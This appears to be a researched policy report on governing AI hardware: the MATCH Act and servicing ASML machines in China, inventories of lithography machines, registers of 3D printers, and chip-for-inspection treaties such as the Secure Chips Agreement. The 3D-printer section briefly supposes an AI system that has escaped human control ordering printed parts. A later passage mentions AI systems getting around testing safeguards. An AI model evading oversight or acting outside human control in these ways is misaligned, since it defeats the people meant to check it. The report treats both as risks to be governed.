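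Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in lithography than in etching and deposition. ChinaTalk judges their etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers an hour, and the companies could not quickly make enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. In lithography, the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai start-up. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen had produced EUV light but not a working chip by December 2025, according to Reuters. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

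### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill to make allied controls as strict as American ones. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a similar bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covered equipment that China could not yet make in large volumes at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It also named specific machines, including all DUV immersion machines, certain advanced etchers, and the tools that make the vertical wiring in stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It called for a policy of denying licences for China but exempted existing foreign-owned factories there, such as Samsung's.

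*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, confirms that the ban was meant to cover machines for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. That would prevent buyers from switching a machine to advanced production, but it would also stop sales to factories that make chips for products such as washing machines.

The bill gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If it became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027. Officials would then have to certify to Congress that the Netherlands, Japan and any other supplier had complied, or list those that had not. The United States would apply its own controls to machines from the listed countries, on the legal basis that they contain American parts, software or technology. The original text allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if an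 ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply, which in this example would move the deadline to 28 August 2027 at the latest.

The original bill's toughest provision would have required a licence for all servicing at the listed Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing applications. It defined servicing to include software updates, training and remote advice. The Senate bill, as introduced, had the same policy.

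Industry objected, and Baumgartner offered a milder version within two weeks. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the draft, reported that it kept the countrywide ban on immersion machines but dropped the ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers. It still required licences for servicing but dropped the policy of refusing them. It also still barred foreign companies from selling to any factory of SMIC, the memory maker CXMT or the flash-storage maker YMTC that the United States had barred from buying American tools.

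The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Baumgartner's amendment of June 2026 kept the softer rule on servicing and set a presumption of denial for exports to key factories (House Rules Committee, 2026). Many descriptions of the bill still reflect the original text. In November, for example, Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines already in China. Under the amended text, whether ASML could service them would depend on how BIS decided each application.

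By July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a news report on the *Tech* (2026) page of Senator Banks's office. That was still the plan on 5 December, but congressional leaders had not published the final wording, including that of the servicing rule.

ChinaTalk argues that the act would make the controls nearly permanent, because a president could no longer loosen them alone. This overstates the effect of the original text, which would have expired after five years.

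### Whether ending service would stop the machines

FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, argues that ending maintenance could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's foreign machines could stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because the engineers ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work directly for the factories if the two companies left.

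Parts would be harder to replace than people. Immersion machines regularly need new laser components, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk could not establish whether these companies would also have to stop deliveries. A Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, might fill part of the gap. IO+ reports that critics also worry Chinese companies would take their machines apart and copy them.

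Ending service would also deprive foreign governments of one of their best potential sources of information about Chinese chip production, a drawback that the debate mostly overlooks. ASML's engineers can see where a machine is, whether it works and how heavily the factory uses it. The softer rule could preserve this source, because BIS could approve servicing on condition that the machine's maker reports what it finds. But China might refuse to let the engineers in on those terms.

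### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", Quell reports. The government objects to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export, especially when national security is involved. Sjoerdsma also argued that the bill covers technology that can't make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). If the bill passes, the government will try to prevent it from taking effect. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters as reporting that the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

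The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly holds that allies should negotiate export controls rather than impose them on each other (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). European governments resisted US controls in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. The governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan dropped the order within months.

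ASML declined to comment on the revised bill in April. China accounted for about 30% of its revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. The company could probably absorb this loss, since it earned €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but complying with the controls could also put it in breach of Chinese law. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

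The sponsors reply that the Netherlands and Japan have had years to negotiate, and that American companies lose business while their rivals keep servicing Chinese factories. Representative John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China could not make its own chips without these machines and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

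Mast and Moolenaar emphasise different things. A ban could slow China considerably if it is years away from replacing the machines. If China is already copying them, a ban might stop ASML from training a competitor, but it would also give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy from that competitor.

Sjoerdsma's point about ordinary chips is harder to answer, because the same immersion machine can print a car's controller or an AI processor. A narrower ban would therefore work only if someone checked how factories used their machines. The bill bans the sale instead, but an inventory with inspections could, in principle, make it possible to allow the sale and monitor how the machine is used.

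### How an inventory of machines would work

The MATCH Act would produce a list of equipment types and factories, but not of individual machines. The April committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require officials to review "key chokepoint" equipment and important factories within 90 days, then annually for five years. The list would be a useful start for an inventory because it would establish which types of machines to count and which factories to look in.

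The inventory would list each machine's serial number, model, owner and building, plus the serial numbers of its light source and main optics. ASML could supply most of the initial lithography entries from its delivery and service records. The owner and the maker would both report each move, and a scrapped machine would stay on the list until an inspector had seen it dismantled. If the world has about 1,500 EUV and immersion machines, a team checking ten a day would get through them all in 150 working days.

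Service logs provide a check independent of the factory's own accounts. A laser wears out with use, so a machine that supposedly ran at 30% of capacity should not need new laser parts as often as one running at full capacity. Inspectors could compare the factory's logs with the supplier's shipments. The check would be weaker in China if domestic companies took over maintenance, because the supplier might then answer to the same government as the factory.

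Inspectors could also compare the wafers a machine has processed with the chips the factory has declared. In this example, the hypothetical EUV machine described earlier is at a factory that declares 45,000 wafers.

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Printing in the machine's log (730,000 exposures at 15 per wafer) | 48,700 |
| Test wafers and repeat exposures, estimated at 5% | − 2,400 |
| Expected output | 46,300 |
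| Declared output | 45,000 |
| **Discrepancy** | **1,300** |

At 40 good processors per wafer, the missing 1,300 wafers could hold 52,000 processors, enough for two training runs of 25,000 chips each. But if test wafers and repeat exposures took up nearly 8% of the machine's work instead of 5%, there would be no gap. Machines can be counted one by one, but estimating their output is more like measuring the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error can hide a dangerous amount.

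Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by tracking masks. Each chip design needs its own set, and a lithography machine identifies each mask it loads, so inspectors could use the machine's log to count the wafers that received a particular design. They could then look for a gap in AI processors alone rather than in the factory's whole output. They would have to confirm that a mask labelled as being for a phone processor was labelled correctly, and chip designers would resist letting outsiders examine their masks. Counting the blank wafers the factory bought and the rejects it destroyed would provide a further check without revealing any designs.

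Lithography machines are a better place to start a machine-by-machine inventory than ordinary etchers and deposition machines, because there are far fewer of them and Chinese companies already make good etchers and deposition machines. EUV machines would come first, because only ASML makes them and China has none in production. The inventory would become less complete once a Chinese company could build its own lithography machines, since ASML and Nikon would have no record of them and inspectors would have to rely on China to declare them.

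## 3D printers as a possible addition to the list

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, so someone with the right file can make a part without going through a supplier. This makes printers obvious candidates for a list of machines governments might want to track. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a developed proposal to register 3D printers alongside AI chips.

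The proposals for AI hardware focus on chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would track AI chips and the equipment that makes them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts lithography machines and chip-design software in its top tier of equipment, followed by supplies such as photomasks and process gases, and then packaging machines.

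The most similar proposal covers a different machine, the benchtop DNA synthesizer, which makes DNA to order. Srimokla and Petrie (2026), in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, worry that these devices "may soon enable bioweapon synthesis in individual labs". Their synthesizer would screen each DNA sequence, run only with a regulator's digital signature, and monitor the synthesis in case someone submits a harmless sequence and then tampers with the machine. They borrow the hardware for the screening and the signature from work on AI chips.

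In *Printers of Mass Destruction*, a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Siluianov (2024) argues that governments should tighten controls on printing technology itself, not only on exports of printed products, because printers might make components for weapons of mass destruction. Siluianov does not suggest a register.

One could argue for adding 3D printers to an inventory of AI hardware on the grounds that they make weapons parts, make parts for other controlled machines, or would give a misused or uncontrolled AI system a way to act physically. The strength of these arguments depends on what printers can produce.

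### What printers can and cannot make

A typical desktop 3D printer melts plastic filament and lays it down in lines. Armed forces are more interested in powder bed fusion, in which a laser or electron beam melts a pattern into a thin layer of metal powder. The machine then spreads fresh powder on top and repeats the process. Afterward, someone has to clean the part, and often heat-treat, machine or polish it.

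*Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists parts that manufacturers have printed, including fuel nozzles, turbine blades, combustion chambers, missile fins, helicopter rotor systems and a minehunter's propeller. Printers can also make entire small drones and some electronic components, such as antennas. But militaries mostly print parts rather than whole weapons. The strength of a printed metal part can vary with the machine, powder and settings, and the resulting defects are hard to detect. Printing is also too slow and labour-intensive for mass production.

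No printer can make an advanced logic chip. Metal printers typically build in layers about 30 micrometres thick, while an EUV machine prints a half-pitch of 13 nanometres, more than 2,000 times finer. A factory forms the H100's 80 billion transistors in a single crystal of silicon. Some printers can embed a finished chip in a part, but the chip still has to come from a factory. Registering printers would therefore add nothing to a count of the world's computing power.

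### Weapons parts

Guns are the most familiar example. The design files for the first working gun made entirely on a 3D printer went online in 2013. According to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), American police reported recovering nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier. The Justice Department did not specify how many of these were made with printers, so it is unclear how much printing contributed to the increase. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite evidence that armed groups in Myanmar print parts for small arms, munitions and drones.

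In 2018, the danger looked smaller for nuclear weapons. *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that 3D printing was already useful for missile components but not developed enough to help make a nuclear weapon's core. Participants at a Stanley Foundation workshop in Berlin the same month judged the proliferation risks "mostly theoretical at this point".

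All of this could justify arms controls on printers, but it would do so just as well if AI did not exist. A printed gun or missile fin has no bearing on who holds AI chips, so adding printers to the chip inventory would achieve nothing.

### Parts for controlled machines

Printing would matter more to an inventory if it let a country make parts it could not buy for centrifuges or lithography machines. Siluianov disagrees with Brockmann and Kelley about centrifuges. Brockmann and Kelley concluded in their SIPRI study that printers could make only some components and supporting equipment, and that printing with maraging steel, a very strong alloy, would most likely be much worse than easier methods. Six years later, Siluianov cites research that rates nine of 33 printing techniques as "high risk" and notes that two of these work with maraging steel.

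Siluianov's evidence does not overturn the earlier conclusion, because a printer that can print the steel may still be unable to print a rotor that survives centrifuge speeds. Siluianov also says that only a handful of American companies had managed to run the high-risk machines with high-strength metals. Still, the SIPRI study is now more than eight years old, and printers have improved.

The most likely use of 3D printers for chipmaking machines is repair. Militaries already print replacements for parts whose original manufacturer has disappeared. If the MATCH Act cut Chinese factories off from ASML's engineers, the factories could probably print some brackets, pipes and housings, but they could not print the lasers or lenses. A list of nearby printers would therefore do little to help inspectors estimate how long an old immersion machine could keep running.

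### A way for AI systems to act

Experts from several sectors at a UNIDIR meeting in February 2026 identified the combination of AI and 3D printing as a significant trend, because AI is lowering the skill needed to work with the materials, machines and software (UNIDIR 2026, summary published in March). Some AI models can now turn a picture into a three-dimensional shape. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) found that existing safeguards on such models were insufficient on their own, but that several layers of defence, including checks on the shape itself, made a usable harmful object much less likely. Those safeguards belong in the AI system and would work without anyone knowing who owns which printer.

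An AI system that had escaped human control would not need to own a printer. It could send a file to a print-on-demand company and pay for the part, and the register would list the printer under a legitimate business's name. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen warn that these companies may already make military parts without realising it. Requiring them to check their customers and screen unusual orders would address the problem more directly than registering their machines.

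An AI system with direct control of a printer would also need a person or a robot to load the powder and finish the part. If robots did this work, they would be at least as important to track as the printers.

### Export controls on metal printers

Governments already restrict exports of the most capable printers, sometimes in the same rules that cover chipmaking equipment. In September 2024, BIS issued an interim rule on quantum computers, semiconductor tools and metal 3D printers. It gave the printers their own classification, 2B910, which covers metal printers that use laser beams, electron beams or electric arcs, according to 3D Printing Industry's *US introduces new ‘anti-terrorism’ 3D printer export controls*. The rule also restricts related software.

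BIS justified the rule by saying that companies already use metal printers to make components for aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems, and that the next generation would allow military capabilities that were not yet realistic. The rule set a presumption of approval for exports to a group of countries that includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and many EU members, and a presumption of denial for groups that include China and Russia.

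*US Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Metal Additive Manufacturing*, a trade-press article, suggests that the rule might eventually affect nearly all 3D printers, because it also covers "specially designed" components and the cheapest plastic printers can make devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun. This seems to be a misreading, since those components are parts of the metal printers, not objects that a printer makes.

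Taiwan added 18 items to its list of strategic high-tech commodities on 11 February 2026, after a public consultation that began the previous November. In *Taiwan SHTC List*, Hamamoto (2026) sorts them into advanced 3D printers, semiconductor tools and quantum computers. The printer entries cover metal powder bed fusion, some high-performance powders, and a related method that melts metal as the machine deposits it. The change took effect immediately, so exporters needed a licence even for goods customers had already ordered.

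Hamamoto's guide comes from a company that sells export-control software, and it matches Taiwan's printer entries to the American class 2B001, not 2B910. Exporters should therefore rely on the official Taiwanese list for the exact limits.

Other governments have similar controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, covers certain printers, lasers and metal powders. The EU's list now goes further than Wassenaar's because political disagreements have blocked some updates to the Wassenaar list. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen note that these lists mostly leave out cheaper printers, even though people can use them to make items for use in war.

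Like the controls on AI chips, these rules produce no running count of the machines and do not cover sales within a country.

### New York and California

American states have begun to regulate 3D printers sold to homes and businesses. New York passed a first-of-its-kind law in 2026 that could require these printers to include technology that blocks them from making guns. Lieb reports that about a third of states had already banned or regulated home-made guns without serial numbers, but those laws apply to the people who make the guns rather than to the equipment.

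California followed in the autumn. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that manufacturers will have to block gun printing, but that existing machines are exempt. The law's main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a technical standards organisation, has acted.

These laws resemble the screening step in Srimokla and Petrie's synthesizer. They depend on software that can recognise a gun part from its shape, which is difficult because a tube might be a barrel or a piece of plumbing. Stevenson (2026), in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, accepts that software could detect specific shapes but argues that it can be evaded in countless ways. Someone could, for example, split a part into several harmless-looking pieces. Stricter software would catch more of these tricks but also reject more ordinary machine parts.

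A signature requirement would be harder to evade, but a regulator would then have to approve every toy, bracket and replacement knob before anyone could print it. Blocking prints also does not require a register, because a manufacturer can install the same software on every printer without recording who buys it.

### Which machines a register could cover

Lieb quotes an estimate from the head of a trade association that the number of 3D printers in the world grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million in 2026. Steady growth would mean an increase of about 39% a year, with roughly 840,000 printers added in the latest year. Sales would be higher, because some buyers were replacing old machines. The estimate is very rough and does not separate desktop printers from industrial metal ones.

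| Machine | Approximate number | Who has them | Could a register work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and immersion lithography machines | 1,500 | A small number of chipmakers | Yes, with a visit to every machine |
| AI chips | Over 20 million | Five companies own 71% of the computing power | Yes, with inspections of a sample |
| High-end metal printers | No reliable public count | Mainly manufacturers, armed forces and laboratories | Possibly, for the most capable models |
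| All 3D printers | Over 3 million | Homes, schools and businesses | No |

On these figures there are far fewer printers than AI chips, so a database could easily hold them all, but it would be hard to check. Inspectors can examine 300 chips in one building, while 300 desktop printers might be in 300 homes. Hobbyists also build printers from ordinary motors, electronics and metal rails, and those printers would be missing from the database unless their owners registered them.

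Inspectors could also tolerate a small gap in a count of AI chips, but one printer is enough to make a gun. Inspectors would have to check 2.85 million of 3 million printers to have a 95% chance of finding a single missing one.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip registration against the charge that it would create a "global panopticon". It argues that chip factories are few and belong to large companies, so regulating them would be no stranger than regulating food. That defence would not work for desktop 3D printers, because governments would have to monitor private homes to regulate them.

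A register of high-end metal printers is more plausible. The machines commonly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and their manufacturers often install and service them, so manufacturers could supply many of the first entries. Governments could start with the models that already need an export licence and require owners to report sales and moves. But the owners would include companies that make medical implants and car parts, and inspectors could not tell from a list of machines which owners were also printing missile components. They would need the printers' job records as well.

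The experts at UNIDIR's meeting preferred to match oversight to what a company is producing and how much harm it could do, rather than treat all 3D printing as a single risk. They were also more worried about digital files than about machines. Siluianov describes a 2023 case in which the American company 3D Systems faced a $27 million penalty for emailing design drawings of military electronics to a subsidiary in China. Even an accurate register of the company's printers would not have stopped the drawings from reaching China.

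## The Secure Chips Agreement: a chip version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to let foreign inspectors count their hardware, because a country that refused could not buy the best chips. None of the controls on chips or chipmaking machines gives countries much reason to accept such inspections. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed the agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025.

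The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found to comply with its safeguards. Belfield does not say what counts as a large quantity. For comparison, the US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad applies above the equivalent of about 758 H100s. The agreement would not cover ordinary computing. Belfield estimates that it would cover less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

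### An agency in five phases

The agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI (the most powerful new models), check that states and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. The IAEA has a similar double role, since it promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. Belfield would build the agency gradually:

1. Government AI safety institutes test new frontier models for dangers, such as whether they help people make biological weapons.
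2. The institutes share their data and agree on how to run the tests.
3. Governments turn the agreed methods into common standards at the international AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023.
4. The agency starts monitoring. It first compares what companies have promised with what they do, then tries out remote checks that don't reveal what a chip is computing.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote checks.

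Inspections come last because governments and companies resist them. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. States did not settle on the IAEA's standard inspection agreement until 13 years after the agency was founded.

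AI inspectors may have less time than the IAEA had to develop a standard inspection agreement. An agency founded in 2027 that moved at the IAEA's pace would not have one until 2040, but in Ansari's optimistic scenario, governments lose their leverage over chip designs by about 2036.

### What members would have to do

Members would regulate their own AI companies first. Developers would have to assess the risks before a large training run, protect the model from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. When Belfield wrote, governments mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a large run. By a rough calculation, 25,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach it in about four months. Governments could stop a company that broke the rules from building up a large stock of chips.

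Members would also track their own chips, starting with a register. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to build it. Random audits would follow, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Later, members would require security features in the chips themselves, such as location checks. They would not withhold chips from countries outside the agency until the fourth and final phase. Until then, the agreement would be much like today's export controls with better enforcement, and a buyer would gain little by accepting inspectors early.

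### Three countries under the agreement

In a hypothetical example, one country makes advanced chips and two others want to buy them. Each buyer has 20,000 H100s and wants 100,000 more, which would cost $3.4 billion at the release price.

| Country | What it must do | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip producer | Regulate its own developers, track its chips, refuse sales to non-compliant states | Some assurance about what its customers are training | The $3.4 billion sale to the buyer that refuses |
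| Buyer that accepts | Pass similar laws, list its chips, admit inspectors | 100,000 new chips and a path to more | Some secrecy, and some control over its AI policy |
| Buyer that refuses | Nothing | Full secrecy and control | Access to new chips |

The producer also protects its own AI companies, because without the agreement a country with weak rules could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven" and attract developers as tax havens attract money. A reseller with chips in stock could still supply the refusing buyer, but a second producer could not easily do so alone, because an advanced chip usually needs American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, South Korean memory and Dutch machines.

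Inspections would be cheap for the accepting buyer. It would have 120,000 chips after the purchase, and inspectors would have to check about 360 of them to have a 95% chance of noticing if 1,000 were missing. At $300 a check, the total would be $108,000. The political burden would be greater, because foreigners would judge the country's laws as well as count its chips, and an unfavourable judgment would stop deliveries.

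A buyer that refused to join would quickly fall behind as the world's stock of computing power grew, an effect Belfield relies on. Developers need each new generation of chips to compete, so stockpiling does not help them for long. A country that refused at first could still join later.

Better algorithms would help the refusing buyer, however. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is one of the lower estimates. After three years, the same 20,000 chips could train a model that would take 540,000 today. The threat of losing access would therefore work less well on countries content to be a few years behind than on those that want the leading models. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

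### Chips for Peace and the Pause Button

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would offer chip buyers other benefits besides the chips. The name refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits, which might be subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity, training or cash. Recipients, many in the Global South, would help decide what they get. A central organisation would write the safety standards and members would put them into law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to both chips and models.

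*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes a system that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing, whereas Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI and try to make it safe. An international body would oversee a register of chips, limits on how many each country produces, and quotas on how many each buyer may have, so even a fully compliant buyer might not get all the chips it wanted. The production limits borrow from OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and from the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs.

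| Question | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines | The United States and its democratic allies | A global body, possibly under the G7, the OECD or the UN |
| Who may join? | States that meet the agency's standards, probably without China at first | Most states that accept the terms | Meant to be global |
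| What do members give? | AI regulation, chip tracking and access for inspectors | Safety rules, export restrictions and, from the richest members, aid | Limits on training, chip production and purchases |
| What do they get? | Advanced chips | Chips, plus a share of the benefits of AI | Assurance that others have stopped too, and safe uses of AI |

All three would struggle to deal with a country that complied until its chips arrived and then withdrew. Members could stop later shipments but could not easily take back 100,000 chips already delivered. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state break the agreement and keep what it had received. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and other countries still disagree about whether it legally left.

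The Pause Button would use offline licensing. Even without an internet connection, a chip would stop or slow down after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. Intel already sells processors with features it can switch on later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that a version based on firmware, the chip's built-in software, needs less than a year of research, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. Offline licensing would also give suppliers the kind of off-switch that makes some buyers distrust American chips.

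### Who controls the supply

Withholding chips works only if a buyer that refuses the agreement can't get good ones elsewhere. Belfield argues that such buyers will remain without an alternative for the foreseeable future, because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build and the companies that dominate it are in a handful of allied countries.

Huawei's chips made up only about 6% of the 2025 total, so China cannot yet supply many buyers abroad. That would change if Chinese factories produced more than China needed. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out of the agreement.

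Belfield also thought smuggling was too small to matter much. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that this is true worldwide but not for China, the main target of the controls. A buyer that refuses the agreement's terms could also rent chips in a member country. O'Keefe would extend the restrictions to cloud computing, and Belfield would have cloud companies report large computing jobs for foreign customers.

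### China

Belfield doubts that China would join the agency, at least at first. The United States and China are rivals, China objects to the chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear espionage. Without China, the inspectors would work in allied data centres and learn nothing directly about the developer that most worries the US government.

Belfield replies that the agreement would be less hostile to China than the 2024 export controls, which cut off advanced chips altogether. The agreement would let China buy them again if it could prove that it complied. This reply has become weaker since January 2026, when the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case. The conditions for those licences do not include international inspections of AI development, and China has less reason to accept inspectors if it can get chips without them.

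O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's commentary in JOLT Digest, argues for inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they don't share American values, because excluding them might lead them to form a rival group. This is a good argument for including China, but China would presumably demand inspections of American data centres in return.

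### A two-tier order

The NPT has long been criticized for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Belfield expects similar complaints about the Secure Chips Agreement, particularly from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips but had no effective frontier AI rules when he wrote.

The agreement's terms are fairer than the NPT's, because producers would have to follow the same rules as buyers. However, the penalty would have little effect on the strongest producer, the United States. Taiwan could in theory stop making chips for an American company that broke the rules, but it relies on the United States for its defence against China.

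In response, O'Keefe proposes giving members generous benefits and adopting procedures that restrain the most powerful ones. He admits that some people in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short. The JOLT Digest commentary addresses the opposite problem of what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology. It argues that China might otherwise make the first offer and build its own alliance.

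Even some supplier countries are resentful. The Dutch government has already objected to American pressure over ASML's exports. In June 2026, a US export-control decision cut off all users' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), a Dutch minister's response, confirmed that Dutch and European users had lost access abruptly and that Europe had no say in the decision. Days after the cutoff, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026), a motion proposed by two members of the Dutch parliament, declared that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. The decision concerned models, not chips, but the Secure Chips Agreement would need Dutch cooperation and would use the same kind of power to deny access.

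### What inspectors would verify

A nuclear inspector can check a declared 500 kg of plutonium against the amount in storage, but an inspector from the AI agency would have to judge whether a country's developers had tested their models well enough. There is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough or how good it must be.

Belfield expects the standards to develop along with the evidence. Tests of each new generation of models would show how dangerous they were, which would also help governments that disagree about the risk. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so the AI agency could also start small. O'Keefe agrees that the content of the standards is an open question, partly because researchers don't yet know how to make very capable AI systems safe. He is also unsure whether states could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, especially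 if governments develop the models themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses a limit on the amount of computing, rather than safety tests, to trigger a pause. Inspectors can measure computing more objectively, and safety tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Experts would lower the limit as algorithms improved, guided by how well models performed on a broad set of tests. A computing limit makes a violation easier to define, but the experts would still have to agree on where to set it.

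A narrower agreement could begin sooner. Producers could sell chips to any country that kept a complete register of its chips and let inspectors check it, whatever the country's rules on AI safety. Inspectors would have a definite standard to apply, since they could check whether each listed chip was in its rack. This narrower agreement would not make AI models safer, but the later phases of Belfield's plan would need the same register.

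### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no government appears to have offered chips in return for international inspections. The United States has used chips as leverage on its own terms. The abandoned AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have based buyers' access to chips on their country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to make deals with undecided states. CNAS (2025) supported building data centres with the Gulf states, provided that safeguards preserved the American lead in computing power. Under both plans, buyers would be accountable to the United States rather than to an international agency.

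The United States would also have trouble meeting Belfield's standard. The AI accord it adopted in autumn 2026 relies on voluntary self-regulation by companies, and Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. An American government could hardly refuse chips to another country for lacking binding rules that the United States also lacks.

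Other governments have moved closer to the idea of an agency. In July 2026 the UN's members held their first meeting devoted to AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

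The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. This suggests that more governments now agree on the danger than in 2023, when Stewart doubted that they would act together. But none of the three requests that Stanciuc describes involves chips. The Netherlands signed, which matters because ASML is based there, but the United States, China, Japan and Britain did not. Without the United States, the signatories could set up an agency but could not control most of the chips.

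In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, governments accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues, however, that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis. Even then, a new agency would need a list of chips to inspect, and compiling one from scratch would take months or years.

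## A draft treaty that would count and monitor almost every AI chip

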